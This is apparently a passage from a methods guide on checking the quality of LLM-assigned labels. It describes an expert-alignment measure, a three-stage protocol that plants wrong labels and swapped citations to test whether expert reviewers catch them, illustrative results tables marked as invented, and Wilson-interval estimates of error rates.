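Havaldar and colleagues propose a measure called expert alignment, which is closer to expert judgement. They worked with doctors, astrophysicists and psychologists to list the criteria each field uses for a task. An LLM then splits an explanation into claims and scores how well they match those criteria. For sepsis, one criterion is being over 65, so "the patient is at risk as they are 72" gets full marks, while a claim based on the patient's demeanour scores poorly.

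This can show that a model uses the wrong criteria, which a clarity rating might not. But the claim about age would earn the same marks for a 72-year-old without sepsis. An explanation can use all the right criteria and still reach the wrong label, so a team also has to test whether reviewers notice such errors.

No published study appears to have compared how many wrong tags domain experts catch when they see the same short tags with and without evidence links. A team that wants to know whether its links help experts catch errors will have to run that comparison on its own labels.

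### A protocol for testing the links

The test has three stages. It needs at least four experts, two to label each item and two others to review it.

Experts first label a sample using the data and the codebook, without seeing the model's labels. Each expert independently chooses a label or abstains, and notes which features led to that choice. They then discuss the items on which they disagreed. This produces a set of answers that the model hasn't influenced, and a kappa that measures how far the experts agree without the model's help. If kappa is low, the codebook needs work before anyone tests the links between labels and evidence.

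The features that the experts noted can also show what a codebook entry is missing. If they consistently look at income before calling a group "thrifty" and the model never cites income, the entry for "thrifty" should require it.

**2. Plant errors.** The team starts with items whose correct label is clear from the first stage and introduces two kinds of seeded error.

| | Wrong label | Swapped citation |
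|---|---|---|
| What changes | A plausible but wrong label replaces the correct one | Real but irrelevant evidence replaces the correct evidence |
| Example | "Thrifty" for a low-income group, citing mean spending of 99 | "Low spending", citing the group's average age |
| Correct response | Reject the label | Accept the label but reject the evidence |

The model should choose the evidence for a wrong label, because it will usually find something that looks convincing. The seeded errors should pass the validator's normal checks. Otherwise the test will measure whether reviewers catch mistakes that software would have removed. If the codebook requires a particular feature for a label, the team can swap a quotation instead, or use a label that allows several kinds of evidence.

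**3. Review with and without links.** Each reviewer sees every item once, and a random half of the labels come with evidence links. A second reviewer sees the same items with the halves reversed, so difficult items don't all fall in one condition. Nobody should review an item they labelled in the first stage, since they may remember their answer.

Reviewers need to answer two questions: is the label right, and, if it links to evidence, does that evidence support it? If a team asks only the first, a reviewer who accepts a correct label with a swapped citation has answered correctly, and the team can't tell whether they noticed the swap. But the second question encourages reviewers to look at the evidence more than they normally would. To measure this effect, the team can leave that question out for some reviewers and compare how often each group opens the links.

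### Reading the results

These invented results cover 200 reviews in each condition, including 40 of wrong labels. In the condition with links, 40 of the 160 correct labels have swapped citations.

| Measure | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught | 22 of 40 (55%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Correct labels wrongly rejected, true citations only | 12 of 160 (7.5%) | 6 of 120 (5%) |
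| Median time per label | 40 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Labels whose evidence the reviewer opened | None to open | 76 of 200 (38%) |
| True citations accepted as support | None shown | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Swapped citations accepted as support | None shown | 34 of 40 (85%) |

The first two rows need to be read together, because a reviewer could catch every wrong label by rejecting all of them. The links seem to help on both measures, but they add 15 seconds of review time per label.

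The last two rows cast doubt on that conclusion. Reviewers accepted irrelevant evidence almost as often as relevant evidence, so they weren't using the links as evidence. They also didn't open the source for 62% of the labels. If the links did improve their judgement, it may have been because seeing a link made them slow down and think about the label.

The improvement could also be due to chance. With only 40 wrong labels in each condition, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference between 55% and 75% runs from about 0 to 40 points. A team would need about 90 wrong labels per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. It would need more if a few reviewers did all the work, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

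If reviewers catch fewer wrong labels with links than without, the links are leading them to accept errors. The team should then look at which wrong labels reviewers accepted and what evidence those labels cited. Requiring a comparison or attaching contrary evidence might fix the problem. If neither does, reviewers will do better without the links.

An interface can record how often reviewers open evidence only if they have to click to see the source. It can still show the cited figure beside the label. A reviewer who never opened the source can't have checked the figure against it, though opening the source doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

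Reviewers are likely to be more careful during a test than in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues warn that planted errors and advance warnings may have made their students more alert. In the invented test, one label in five is wrong, so reviewers would soon learn to expect errors. After the main test, a team can hide a few seeded errors in everyday batches to check whether reviewers still catch them at the same rate. Reviewers should know that this may happen, and the team needs to keep a list of the seeded errors so that it can remove them all from the final data.

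### Estimating how many labels are wrong

The seeded test measures how well reviewers catch planted errors. The team chose the test's error rate, so the team needs a separate random sample, with no planted errors, to estimate how many of the model's own labels are wrong.

Suppose experts review 200 randomly chosen labels and find that 10 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, but another 200 labels would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of labels, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

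(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.05 and n = 200, this gives 0.0585 ± 0.0311, or about 2.7% to 9.0%. A full set of 10,000 labels could therefore contain about 270 to 900 wrong ones. Narrowing the range to about one percentage point either side of 5% would require reviewing roughly 1,800 labels.

The Wilson interval is better than the simpler p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n) when errors are rare. If the experts find no errors in 200 labels, the simpler formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the whole dataset is certain to be correct. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%, which allows for up to 190 wrong labels in 10,000.

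Neither formula accounts for errors that the experts miss. If they caught 75% of the wrong labels in the seeded test, the 10 errors they found probably represent about 13, and the error rate is closer to 6.7%. This assumes that the model's own errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. The model's errors may be harder to spot, because the team planted errors only on items whose correct label was clear.

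The overall error rate can also be low when one label is often wrong. Spread evenly over nine codebook entries, 200 labels give about 22 per entry. One error among 22 gives a Wilson interval from about 1% to 22%, which is too wide to tell a reliable label from a poor one. It makes sense to review extra examples of any label whose errors would be harmful, such as "sepsis", and to report its error rate separately. If the team includes those extra reviews in the overall rate, it has to weight each label's error rate by the label's share of the full dataset.
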